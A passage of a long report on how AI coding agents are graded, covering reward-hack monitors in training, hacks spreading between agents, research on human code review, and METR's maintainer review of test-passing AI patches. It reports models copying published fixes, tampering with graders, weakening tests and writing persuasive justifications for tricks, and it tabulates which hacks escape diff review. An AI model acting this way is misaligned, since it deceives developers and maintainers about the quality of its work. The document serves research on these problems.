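| Passed and flagged ("hacked resolved") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without a flag ("clean resolved") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained without the monitor passed more often, so a developer who looked only at the test results would have preferred it. Late in its training, however, the pass rate could stay high while the share of clean passes dropped sharply.

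The introduction to *The Verification Horizon* credits these gains to the task-quality judge and the monitor together. But the results table compares training with and without the monitor, and gives no separate figure for the judge. The monitor that penalized hacks in training also counted them afterwards, so if the model learned a trick that the monitor does not recognize, passes that used it would count as clean. The team's regular search for new tricks makes this less likely but cannot rule it out.

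### Searching for leaks before training

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by Xiaomi's LLM-Core team, describes a more extensive defense. In early experiments, the team's model often obtained published fixes, for example by installing a newer release of the software and reading its source code. The team wrote corrected versions of these episodes and added them to the training data. It also removed leftover files that could reveal a solution, blocked the network and told agents not to look for existing fixes.

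A "hack agent" then searched each environment for remaining leaks. It found many that the developers had not seen in training and had missed in their cleanup. The developers kept fixing leaks and rerunning the agent until it found no working exploit in any environment. During the final training run, an AI grader set the reward to zero whenever it confirmed that an attempt relied on a leaked answer. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts, but with about 25,000 attempts per training step, that could still mean several hundred hacks per step.

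A low rate of confirmed hacks does not show that the model has stopped looking for answers. Gui tested MiMo-V2.6-Flash, the smaller of the two models, and found that it searched outside the repository on several tasks. In a well-sealed environment, such searches find nothing and so would not count as confirmed hacks. Gui also cites an audit by Vals.ai, a company that evaluates AI models, titled *Two-Thirds of MiMo v2.6's Coding Tasks Leak the Answer*. If that is right, the hack agent missed many of these leaks.

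For most coding tasks, Xiaomi's grader also compared passing patches with one another. A language model judged whether the approach was suitable, whether the code was precise and followed the project's conventions, and whether the change was small and free of side effects. Reviewers consider much the same things, but still only patches that passed the tests could earn a reward.

The method shifts credit from poorer passing patches to better ones. Suppose 8 of 16 attempts at a task pass. Each pass would normally receive a credit of 0.5, which is its reward of 1 minus the group's average of 0.5. If the grader halves the credit of the four poorer passing patches, the training program scales up all eight credits by 4/3 to keep the total unchanged. The better patches then get about 0.67 each and the poorer ones about 0.33.

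### Hacks that spread between agents

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied whether one agent's hacks can spread to others. They gave four small open models documents about how a test program works and can be fooled, then trained them on programming problems with that program's verdict as the main reward. All four models learned to hack, where a submission counted as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the flawed test program and failed a stricter one.

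In a variant where the instructions described the tricks, forbidding them delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it. Ludwig and colleagues' instruction worked much better, but they gave it to finished models without training them further. An instruction may lose its effect once training rewards the agent for ignoring it.

Hu and colleagues then showed other models examples of a hacking agent's code that had passed the tests on different problems. With ten such examples from the more influential of two source agents, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 84.9% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. The source agents' hacks came from a deliberately flawed setup, so these rates do not measure how common such copying is in practice. They do suggest that missing a hack in review can cause further harm, because the merged code can serve as an example for the next agent.

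### Why developers keep using tests

Tests take little human time to reuse, even if they took many hours to repair. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing reported faults. Dan and colleagues could then use the tests to grade 11 systems on 642 tasks, a total of 7,062 patches. At half an hour per patch, human review would have taken about 3,500 hours, plus another 321 for each additional system.

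Developers can also rerun a test on the same patch, whereas a maintainer who reviews a pull request again makes a new decision, perhaps for different reasons. Xiaomi's team ran the tests eight times on each task that had a reference fix, to find tasks with unstable results. In the old version of SWE-Bench Pro, 44 attempts by two models failed because the grader could not install the hidden tests over files that the agent had edited. No attempt failed for that reason once the grader was fixed.

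Anyone with access to a test can read it and see why a patch failed, which made OpenAI's audits possible. When developers find a hack, they can often block it for every later attempt. For example, some agents that could not download a software package created a fake one outside their patch. Their work passed when Dan and colleagues ran the tests in the agent's own environment, but failed when they applied only the patch to a fresh copy and ran the tests there.

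Repairs have mostly dealt with tests that are too strict, often by adding the missing requirement to the description. Weak tests are harder to fix, because someone has to write better ones. The engineers on SWE-Bench Pro V2 wrote no new tests and dropped 33 of the 34 tasks with weak tests. A sealed environment also cannot stop a model from recalling a fix it saw in training.

### Which hacks show up in the diff

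A maintainer usually judges a change by its diff, the list of lines it adds and removes. None of these audits reports maintainers' verdicts on hacked patches, so the last column below is a judgment based on what each diff would contain.

| What the agent did | What the diff shows | Would a reviewer catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the published fix | A normal, correct change | No |
| Tampered with the grader outside the repository | Nothing | No, though a test run on a clean copy would |
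| Weakened existing tests | Changed test files | Yes, if the reviewer reads them |
| Special-cased a tested input | A branch for one particular value | Usually |
| Added workarounds to pass more tests | Hidden errors, looser checks, unneeded code | Often, as poor code |
| Left out behavior that the tests do not check | Plausible but incomplete code | Only if the reviewer notices the gap |

Retrieving solution artifacts and looking up an external fix were the only behaviors associated with higher pass rates in the Qwen Team's data. Both can happen without leaving a trace in the diff, so detecting them requires examining how the agent arrived at the patch, as the Qwen and Xiaomi monitors do. Diff review would be more useful against fitting the visible tests, which was the most common behavior in that data.

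Review could also help with workarounds. *MiMo-V2.6* describes "maintainer-oriented audits" of models trained without the grader that compares patches. Under pressure to pass tests, these models increasingly suppressed error messages, relaxed input checks and added code for compatibility problems that might never arise. Models trained with the grader tended to write smaller patches that stayed within the request. The report gives no counts, but a reviewer could object to each of these workarounds from the diff alone.

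A hack can be visible in the diff and still look legitimate. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, one trick relied on a file that resembled ordinary test configuration. As another trick passed from agent to agent, the code more often included a justification for it, and the justifications became more persuasive. AI reviewers blocked most hacks, but most reviewers let more through when they could see that the tests had passed. The strictest reviewers rejected some genuine solutions. Human maintainers may react differently, but they too usually see the CI result before they read the code.

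A copied fix can be good code, so a maintainer has no reason to reject it for its quality. But it can make the agent seem better at fixing bugs than it is, and rewarding it trains the agent to copy. If maintainers judged patches for bugs that were already fixed, copying would probably be rewarded even more than it is with tests, since maintainers are most likely to accept the patch closest to their project's own fix. Newly reported bugs usually have no published fix to copy, so merge decisions on current pull requests avoid most of this problem, even if reviewers cannot recognize a copied fix.

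## Research on human code review as a quality gate

Whether reviewers would catch an agent's tricks depends on how they review code in practice. Software-engineering researchers studied this long before coding agents became common, by reading review comments, surveying developers and analyzing millions of pull requests. Their results suggest that reviewers caught some defects but dealt more with maintainability. Merge decisions also depended on whether the change fit the project's plans and, to a disputed extent, on who wrote it.

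### What reviewers comment on

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) compares what Microsoft's developers expected from review with what it produced. The developers used a tool called CodeFlow, in which the developer who wrote a change chooses reviewers, who comment on individual lines and eventually sign off. Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 developers review code, interviewed them, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. They then sorted 570 comments from 200 randomly chosen discussions into categories.

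The programmers most often gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code (44% ranked it first), but only 14% of the comments were about defects. The largest category, 29% of the comments, suggested improvements that did not affect correctness, such as making code clearer or removing unused lines. The second largest was questions and answers about what a change did and why.

Most of the comments about defects concerned small logic errors, such as a wrong condition or a case the author had overlooked. Only five concerned security. Some developers complained that colleagues commented on formatting, which is easy to check, and missed serious problems. Bacchelli and Bird warn against relying on review to find deep or subtle defects. This supports the expectation that reviewers would spot a special-cased input more easily than missing behavior.

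Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, report similar proportions at Microsoft. About 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect, and at least half concerned long-term maintainability. The two-page paper accompanied a talk and does not explain how they classified the comments.

Its title claims more than these figures can support. *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a blog post by Entropic Thoughts, objects that the share of comments about defects doesn't measure the share of defects that reviewers detect. Suppose reviewers leave 100 comments on a set of changes, and 15 of them identify real bugs. Review caught three quarters of the bugs if the changes contained 20, but only a tenth if they contained 150. The share of comments about defects is 15% in both cases. That share may also be low because authors and tests removed many bugs before review.

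Other findings suggest that review by a second person helps. *Pull Request Decisions Explained* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which patches approved by their own authors were prone to defects. Those authors may also have been less careful in other ways, so the lack of a second reviewer may not fully explain the defects.

### How much depends on the reviewer

Programmers report that reviewers give better feedback on code they know. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to identify subtle defects. Programmers also said that finding defects required more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review.

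Czerwonka and colleagues asked code authors how useful they found the review comments they received. Authors considered 33% of comments useful when the reviewer had never reviewed that part of the code before, and about 67% by the reviewer's third review of it. Comments were also less useful on larger changes, noticeably so from about 20 changed files.

A company could hire programmers to grade its agents' patches, but programmers who did not know the projects would probably give shallower verdicts than the maintainers. Judging by the rise from 33% to 67%, they could learn quickly if each kept reviewing the same code. They would still lack some ways of getting information that the Microsoft developers in Bacchelli and Bird's study had. Those developers ran the changed code, emailed questions to the author, and in 20% to 40% of cases talked to the author in person.

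Czerwonka and colleagues cite estimates that developers at one company spent six hours a week reviewing other people's changes, and that the median change waited about 24 hours for all its approvals.

### Which pull requests maintainers merge

Comments show what reviewers noticed, but training on merge decisions uses only the final outcome. *An Exploratory Study of the Pull-based Software Development Model* (2014) examined 166,884 pull requests to 291 GitHub projects. Maintainers merged about 85% of them, and 30% of those merges happened within an hour of submission.

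The researchers trained a program to predict these decisions and found that it needed only three facts: how often people had recently changed the same files, how large the project was, and how many files the pull request touched. None of these measures whether the code works. The program was right 86% of the time, hardly better than predicting a merge every time. It was much better at ranking pull requests. Given one that was merged and one that wasn't, it scored the merged one higher about 94% of the time.

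Tsay, Dabbish and Herbsleb (2014), in *Influence of Social and Technical Factors for Evaluating Contribution in GitHub*, put more weight on relationships. They analyzed 659,501 pull requests to 12,482 projects. Maintainers had merged 72% of the pull requests. Their statistical model estimates how each factor changes the odds of a merge (the probability of a merge divided by the probability of no merge) when the other factors stay the same.

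Including tests raised the odds of a merge by 17%. Each standard deviation of earlier activity in the project raised them by 36%. The odds were 187% higher if the contributor followed the maintainer on GitHub. For a pull request with a 72% chance of a merge, these increases would bring the chance to about 75%, 78% and 88%, respectively. The figure for earlier activity is not directly comparable with the other two because it depends on the size of the unit, while the others compare pull requests with and without a given feature.

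These associations do not show that maintainers favored their acquaintances over better code. Long-time participants probably know what a project needs, so their changes may deserve a higher merge rate. The model included the size of each change and whether it came with tests, but no measure of whether the code was correct. The estimates also depended heavily on which other factors the model included. Across four versions of the model, the effect of tests ranged from 2% to 17%, and the effect of following the maintainer ranged from 35% to 264%.

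Dey and Mockus (2020), in *Effect of Technical and Social Factors on Pull Request Quality*, criticized earlier research for often covering relatively few projects. Zhang and colleagues then assembled 3,347,937 pull requests from 11,230 projects, with 95 facts about each. Their preprint, *Pull Request Decision Explained* (2021), reports that five factors accounted for 83% of the variation that their main model could explain:

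- whether the person who closed the pull request had also written it (31%)
- how long it stayed open (21%)
- how many reviews the person closing it had done in the project (14%)
- whether it had received any comments (12%)
- whether its author belonged to the project's core team (5%)

Including tests accounted for about 0.01%. Of the factors in individual pull requests that Tsay and colleagues examined, the strongest was whether the contributor followed the maintainer. Zhang and colleagues detected no effect of following when someone other than the author made the decision. Timing may explain part of the difference, because some people may start following a maintainer who has just merged their work, and Zhang and colleagues counted only contributors who followed the maintainer before opening the pull request.

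Several of the five factors describe the review itself and may not influence the decision. A maintainer who sees a problem will usually comment on it, and a pull request with a problem stays open longer. The model can therefore predict many refusals from comments and delays without identifying what the maintainer objected to.

The first factor is a problem for the data because authors closed their own pull requests in 43.6% of cases. Most of these authors were core members who could merge their own work, though a colleague may have reviewed it first. Others were outside contributors, who can withdraw a pull request but usually cannot merge it. A company that wanted independent verdicts would have to remove these cases and would lose almost half the data.

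Even when another person decided, there was often no written sign of scrutiny. Zhang and colleagues give these merge rates:

| Who closed the pull request | With comments | Without comments |
|---|---|---|
| Its author | 74.5% | 88.3% |
| Someone else | 82.1% | 93.3% |

Maintainers merged 93.3% of other people's pull requests that had received no comments. Some of these were probably simple changes that a maintainer read and found correct, but maintainers may have barely read others before merging them.

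### Test results and merging

Tests influence merge decisions, so passing tests and maintainer acceptance are not independent signals. *Work Practices and Challenges in Pull-Based Development* (Gousios, Zaidman and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 749 people who merged pull requests on GitHub, mostly in busy projects. Three quarters of the projects used continuous integration to help judge quality. Respondents said that a successful test run increased their trust in a change, and some tested changes by hand when the automatic results did not convince them.

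Zhang and colleagues' preprint separately analyzes the 954,386 pull requests that used CI. In this group, the share of failed CI runs accounted for 18% of the variation that the model explained, far more than any other technical property of the change. Each one-standard-deviation increase in that share lowered the odds of a merge by 35%, which would reduce an 80% chance of a merge to about 72%.

Failed runs therefore made a merge less likely but did not rule it out. The measure includes early failures that the author later fixed, so it does not show how often maintainers merged a change whose last run had failed. Maintainers can have good reasons to merge such a change, for example when a test is unreliable or was already failing before the change.

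Changes that pass the tests can still fail review. *An Exploratory Study of the Pull-based Software Development Model* examined 350 pull requests recorded as unmerged and attributed only 1% to failed tests. Many of the rest may never have been tested automatically, since GitHub projects reportedly underused CI services at the time (*Continuous integration in a social-coding world*, 2015). But no test would have detected most of the other reasons for refusal, such as a duplicate change or an unwanted feature.

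CI also seems to have replaced part of the reviewers' work. The presence of comments accounted for 25% of the explained variation in projects without CI, but only 10% in projects with it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that without CI, contributors can get feedback only from reviewers. With this division of work, passing tests and maintainer acceptance stay fairly independent signals only if maintainers still read the changes that pass.

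### Why maintainers refuse changes

The 350 unmerged pull requests in *An Exploratory Study of the Pull-based Software Development Model* give more direct evidence about refusals than the regressions do. The researchers read each pull request's discussion and assigned one reason why it was not merged. The table groups these reasons.

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Timing: a better pull request replaced it (18%), it conflicted with other work (5%), or the project had moved on (4%) | 27% |
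| Direction: the project postponed the change (8%), did not need it (6%) or already had it (2%) | 16% |
| The implementation was incorrect, incomplete or below the project's standards | 13% |
| The contributor did not follow the project's process for pull requests | 9% |
| Tests failed | 1% |
| The project had in fact merged it | 19% |
| No reason could be identified | 15% |

Of these pull requests, 66% were real refusals with an identifiable reason. Only about a fifth of those refusals were due to faulty code or failed tests. The fraction rises to nearly half if it also includes all cases where the maintainer chose another pull request because it solved the problem better, which is partly a judgment about code.

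Maintainers described their decisions differently. Gousios and colleagues gave them a list based on these categories and asked for their top three reasons for refusing a pull request. Technical quality came first, chosen for 85% of the projects, followed by failed tests (55%) and disregard for project conventions (48%). Some of the gap arises because the two results measure different things. A reason can be among the top three in most projects and still explain a minority of refusals. Maintainers may also have named the reasons they considered most important, even if many pull requests were refused because they had become obsolete.

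Answers to an open-ended question in the same survey match the hand-read cases better. When asked what decided whether they accepted a change, maintainers most often mentioned code quality and style, but many also considered whether the change fit the project's goals and technical design. A well-written feature that nobody wants does not fit those goals.

Some pull requests fail because nobody answers. Gousios, Storey and Bacchelli (2016) surveyed 645 contributors for a companion paper to the maintainer survey. The contributors' most frequent difficulties were social, above all slow or missing responses from maintainers. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Li and colleagues in which contributors most often said that pull requests were abandoned because maintainers did not respond. Maintainers told Gousios and colleagues that the most common cause of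 delay was a shortage of available reviewers.

A refusal is therefore a poor label for bad code. If a company trained a model to predict merges and treated every unmerged pull request as a bad example, the proportions in the table imply that about 14 of every 100 bad examples would have a recorded fault in the code or tests, or 32 if those replaced by better pull requests also count. Nineteen would be changes that the project had actually merged. Reading the discussions could improve the labels, but even human readers could not find a reason for the refusal in 15 of the 100.

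A merge is more informative, since someone with authority decided to include the change. But because projects merge most pull requests, a model can predict the outcome well without learning much about code. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) used only information available when a pull request opens, such as the length of its description, the size of the change and the popularity of the project. Its best models reached an F1 score above 0.95, but if 85% of pull requests end in a merge, a program that always predicts a merge already scores about 0.92. Features of the text were among the most influential, so an agent trained with such a model as its reward could raise its score by rewording its descriptions without improving its code.

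### Newcomers, gender and disagreement

The evidence on how reviewers treat newcomers is mixed. Tsay and colleagues found that pull requests with many comments were much less likely to be merged, but this hardly applied to contributors already active in the project. But Gousios, Storey and Bacchelli cite a study by Baysal and colleagues in which occasional contributors received preferential treatment, apparently because they submitted smaller changes.

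In Zhang and colleagues' preprint, a contributor's first pull request to a project had 5% lower odds of being merged than later ones. This difference disappeared when the model included only pull requests decided by someone other than their author. The advantage of core members also disappeared, which suggests that their pull requests did better overall partly because they could merge their own work.

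The contributor's gender had a statistically detectable effect, but it accounted for only 0.05% of the explained variation in the main model and 0.54% when someone other than the contributor made the merge decision. These averages could hide stronger bias in particular projects. The researchers also didn't compare identical code from different people, so merge rates could look equal even if maintainers held one group to a higher standard and its members responded by submitting better work.

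In some projects, a contributor's employer was also related to whether their changes were accepted. *Does Code Quality Affect Pull Request Acceptance?* (2019) describes research on a commercial project in which developers' experience and affiliation significantly predicted the outcome. In Zhang and colleagues' data, maintainers overall merged changes from their own company's employees more often than changes from outsiders, but Facebook's maintainers did the reverse. In a model that included other factors, a shared employer explained only 0.3% of the variation.

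Pull request records cannot show how often two maintainers would disagree about the same change, because each pull request has one final outcome. Indirect evidence, such as the effect of familiarity on feedback at Microsoft, suggests that verdicts depend on who gives them. Standards also seem to differ between projects. Gousios and colleagues point out that the two large studies from 2014 found very different dominant factors: recent activity in the same files in one and social connection in the other. They suggest that projects may not share a common process for evaluating contributions. If so, a model trained on many projects' decisions would learn a mixture of local standards and might need information about the project to predict the verdict.

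### Bots and trust in the author

Before language models could write whole patches, simpler programs opened pull requests, for example to update a library. Wyrich and colleagues found in 2021 that maintainers merged 37% of bots' pull requests, compared with 73% of those from humans, according to Qi and colleagues. Alfadel and colleagues found the same year that projects declined a third of the security updates proposed by Dependabot, a bot that updates libraries.

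These figures do not show whether maintainers would treat the same change differently if it came from a bot rather than a person. Bots propose different kinds of changes than people do, and a bot that proposes an update for every new version of a library can make its own earlier proposals obsolete. Qi and colleagues also cite two studies in which maintainers experienced bot activity as noise, so some maintainers may have ignored proposals they would have considered from a colleague.

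A maintainer with little time can reasonably consider who wrote a change, because knowing that the person's last twenty changes worked is some evidence about the next one. In the survey by Gousios and colleagues, maintainers rarely named an author's record as a reason to accept a change. But when they described how they judged quality, the author's reputation was the most important social signal, and one maintainer asked, "what history did we have with him/her?"

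Reputation also affects what people submit. Gousios, Storey and Bacchelli found that many contributors used their public work on GitHub as a portfolio. This visibility seemed to encourage them to check their changes before submitting them, and some feared that a rejection would damage their reputation. Maintainers deciding whether to merge human code were therefore judging changes that contributors had already screened, often with their own reputations at risk. An agent has no comparable personal stake, though Qi and colleagues found that maintainers accepted more of an agent's performance fixes when it had a good record in their repository.

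## An experiment in which maintainers reviewed test-passing patches

Ordinarily, a maintainer's decision to merge a patch can depend on the author's reputation, the project's plans or the maintainer's workload as well as the code. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, published in March 2026 by METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, describes an experiment that removed most of these influences. Maintainers reviewed AI-written patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, without being told who or what had written each one. The published figures imply that they accepted about 39% of these patches. They accepted 68% of the human-written fixes that their projects had merged.

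### How METR set up the reviews

METR recruited four active maintainers by email. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from earlier runs of five models by the research group Epoch AI: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model attempted each task once.

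METR says that maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, but not all of these passed the tests. The appendix lists 30, 51, 60, 61 and 63 passing patches for the five models, 265 in total. The other 31 match the number of failing patches that maintainers saw in a pilot and a later check. The main comparison therefore uses 265 AI patches and 47 golden patches, a random half of the originals. One analysis in the appendix gives a total of 329 reviewed patches that passed the tests, which matches neither 265 nor 312, the total with the golden patches included.

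Before each review, METR removed any debugging files the agent had left behind and uploaded the patch to a private GitHub copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the bug. The maintainer then accepted the patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. METR paid maintainers by the hour and added a bonus when other reviewers rated their work highly. This probably made the reviews more careful than those behind many of the quick, comment-free merges in GitHub's records.

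The maintainers knew that humans had written some of the patches, but not which ones. METR acknowledges that they could have guessed, because AI models have recognizable habits and a maintainer might remember a fix the project had merged.

Maintainers also reviewed several patches for the same bug, and could have become stricter as they learned more about it. METR found no sign of this. The chance of acceptance rose by 1.6 percentage points with each later round of reviews, well within the margin of error.

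### Correcting for disagreement about good patches

The golden patches served as a check on the reviewers. Maintainers had merged all of them, yet METR's reviewers accepted only 68%. They were usually close to accepting the rest. On average, they rated golden patches as 90% of the way to mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or more. METR concludes that the final details depend partly on personal judgment. Standards may also have changed in the years since the original merges.

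Developers also disagree when they judge only whether a patch is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a study by Le and colleagues in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers independently judging each one. All five agreed on 62.4% of the patches. The developers did not maintain the projects and did not have to decide whether the code suited a project's style.

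To correct for the reviewers' strictness, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by the rate for golden patches. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the corrected score is:

```
34% / 68% = 50%
```

A corrected score of 100% would mean that maintainers accept a model's patches as often as golden patches. The table compares the average results for the five models. The gaps and standard errors come from METR, and the percentages follow from the gaps. Patches that failed the tests count as rejected.

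| | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that passed the tests | 58% | 58% |
| Patches that maintainers would merge | 23% | 33% |
| Gap in percentage points | 34.9 | 24.2 |
| Standard error of the gap | 2.2 | 2.7 |

METR's summary says maintainers would not merge "roughly half" of the passing patches, even after the correction. The table implies a share of about 42% with the correction and 61% without it.

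The correction assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as they reject golden ones. It ignores any bad patches that maintainers accepted, and these would make the corrected scores too high. If maintainers recognized some golden patches and accepted them for that reason, the 68% acceptance rate for golden patches would be too high and the corrected AI scores too low.

The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 54% to 80%, and METR's standard error of 2.7 excludes this uncertainty. The corrected gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 54% and about 29 points with a baseline of 80%. The gap is therefore real, but its size is less certain than the published standard error suggests.

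METR also tried counting a passing patch as a success if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to mergeable. Under this more lenient criterion, the uncorrected gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so about a third of the gap came from patches that the maintainers considered nearly finished.

### Patches that failed the tests

METR's main analysis assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. The uncorrected merge rate therefore cannot exceed the test score, so only the size of the gap between them is informative.

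The 31 failing patches, which covered 27 tasks, provide a check on the assumption. A valid patch had failed the tests in only one of those tasks (3.7%). Applying that rate to all the failing patches barely changed METR's results.

The sample is small, METR did not choose it at random, and OpenAI's audits found many tests that reject valid solutions, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 19%. Even at that rate, maintainers would approve only about 8 more patches per 100 attempts, less than a quarter of the uncorrected gap.

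### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

Maintainers sorted their rejections into three main groups. "Core functionality" meant the patch did not properly fix the bug or contained bugs of its own. "Breaks other code" meant the patch damaged something else in the project. "Code quality" covered problems such as wordy code or code that did not follow the project's conventions.

The kinds of failure differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that failed to fix the bug. Maintainers accepted only slightly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and many of its attempts moved from failing the tests to passing them with poor code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of the Anthropic models.

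Simon Ritter, an executive at the Java company Azul, objected in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) that some of the quality complaints may be matters of taste. He also noted that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code. Taste alone cannot easily explain the gap, because the same maintainers applied their preferences to the golden patches, and the correction accounts for that. It also cannot explain the rejections for core functionality, which suggest that some faulty patches passed the tests.

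METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
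| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' verdicts, so a company choosing a model for its own projects could choose differently depending on which ranking it used. The exact minutes deserve little weight, because most tasks in the benchmark take similar amounts of time and METR had to extrapolate beyond that range. METR also doesn't mention correcting for the 68% baseline in its description of the method, so part of the drop may come from strictness that maintainers also applied to the golden patches.

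### METR's smaller comparison from 2025

An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), describes in more detail what tests miss. METR wanted to explain why experienced open-source developers in its early 2025 experiment worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. The result was surprising because Claude 3.7 Sonnet could at the time complete about half of one-hour tasks in METR's automatically graded tests.

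METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from that experiment, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing library. Human developers had needed 1.3 hours on average. The agent could not see the tests, and 38% of its attempts passed them, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR excluded attempts in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

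METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and considered none mergeable. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other weaknesses in the code. One of the four also failed to implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took.

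One passing patch added a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji or combined letters. It passed all 26 human-written tests. METR's reviewers objected that it was wordy, repeated type checks and ignored an existing function that counts the characters. It also contained this check (simplified):

```javascript
count = breaks.length + 1;
if ( count === 0 ) {
    return '';
}
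```

The length of a list is never negative, so `count` is always at least 1 and the program never reaches the `return` line. Code that never runs cannot make a test of the function's behavior fail, but a reader can see that the code serves no purpose.

Another patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the human version. The task was to write a function that runs some code on every item in a list. The agent's function skipped empty positions and returned the list, whereas the human version did not skip them and returned nothing. The task description didn't specify which behavior was correct on either point, and the tests didn't check. METR did not count this as an error, but a maintainer would have to decide which behavior the library's users should be able to rely on.

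In a third task, the tests caught a bug that someone reading only the agent's few added lines could easily have missed. Hypothesis generates sample data for a given type, and users can register their own rule for doing so. The agent's code ignored rules that users had registered for the new kind of type, and two tests failed, though METR found nothing wrong with the code's style. Review therefore works better as an addition to tests than as a replacement.

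The 2025 result looks much worse for AI than the 2026 one, but the two are hard to compare. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average in 2025, compared with about 17 in 2026. METR's staff counted missing tests as a failure in 2025, but METR told maintainers to ignore them in 2026. This difference did not decide the outcome, because every patch in 2025 had at least three of the five kinds of problems. However, only four of the patches reviewed in 2025 had passed the tests. If each had a 39% chance of acceptance, as in 2026, reviewers would still reject all four about 14% of the time.

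METR's developer experiment may also be out of date as evidence about AI's usefulness. METR (2026) later reported that a new version of the experiment had problems because developers were reluctant to work without AI, which affected which tasks they included.

### Whether the gap is growing

In the 2026 study, test scores rose faster than maintainers' acceptance rate. With the correction, the difference was 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5), which is not statistically significant by the usual threshold. The difference fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1) when METR left out GPT-5 and kept only the four models that had led the field at their release.

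The projects also differed:

| Project | Corrected gap (standard error) | Extra yearly rise in test scores (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 18.3 points (4.6) | −12.1 points (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 points (4.1) | 21.4 points (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 points (5.2) | 23.7 points (10.5) |

All three projects show a gap, but in scikit-learn maintainer acceptance rose faster than test scores, by an amount within the margin of error. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so their figures could reflect either the project's standards or the reviewer's own.

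The share of passing patches that maintainers found acceptable stayed about the same or rose slightly over time, even though the merge rate rose by fewer points a year than test scores. METR's corrected and uncorrected results together imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and the uncorrected merge rate by about 12.5. If maintainers had accepted a constant 39% of passing patches, the merge rate would have risen by about 11 points a year. The share should have fallen if training had increasingly taught models to satisfy tests at the expense of good code, but five models are too few to rule out such a decline.

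Entropic Thoughts' reanalysis, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, makes the much stronger claim that METR's merge rates show no improvement in programming ability for over a year. The post compares three descriptions of the five merge rates: a steady rise, a single jump around the end of 2024, and no change. For each one, the author left out one model at a time, fitted the description to the remaining models and predicted the missing rate. The average squared error was 0.0129 for the steady rise, 0.0117 for the jump and 0.0100 for no change, so no change predicted best.

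These errors correspond to typical misses of about 11, 11 and 10 percentage points, so all three descriptions predict about equally poorly. The last four models were released within about seven months of one another. Improvement at 12.5 points a year would have added only about 7 points in that time, and each model's merge rate has a standard error of 4 or 5 points. The data are therefore compatible with both no progress and rapid progress during 2025.

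Entropic Thoughts' conclusion about programming ability is also too broad. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of tasks passed rose from 51 to 63, and the maintainers' complaints became less serious. A clumsily written patch that fixes the bug is better than one that doesn't, even if a maintainer would reject both.

Joel Becker, a METR researcher, expects the gap to matter less over time. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, he argues that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold shortfall would disappear quickly. His forecast relies on other measurements of AI progress, and the study's own trend data are too noisy to support or refute it.

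Testing the forecast would require repeating the study with newer models. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. Entropic Thoughts pointed out that nobody had measured merge rates for later models as carefully, and METR's *Notes*, the series in which the study appeared, included no follow-up as of mid-November 2026. Later benchmarks cite the study as a reason for grading patches by maintainers' criteria, but they use different methods.

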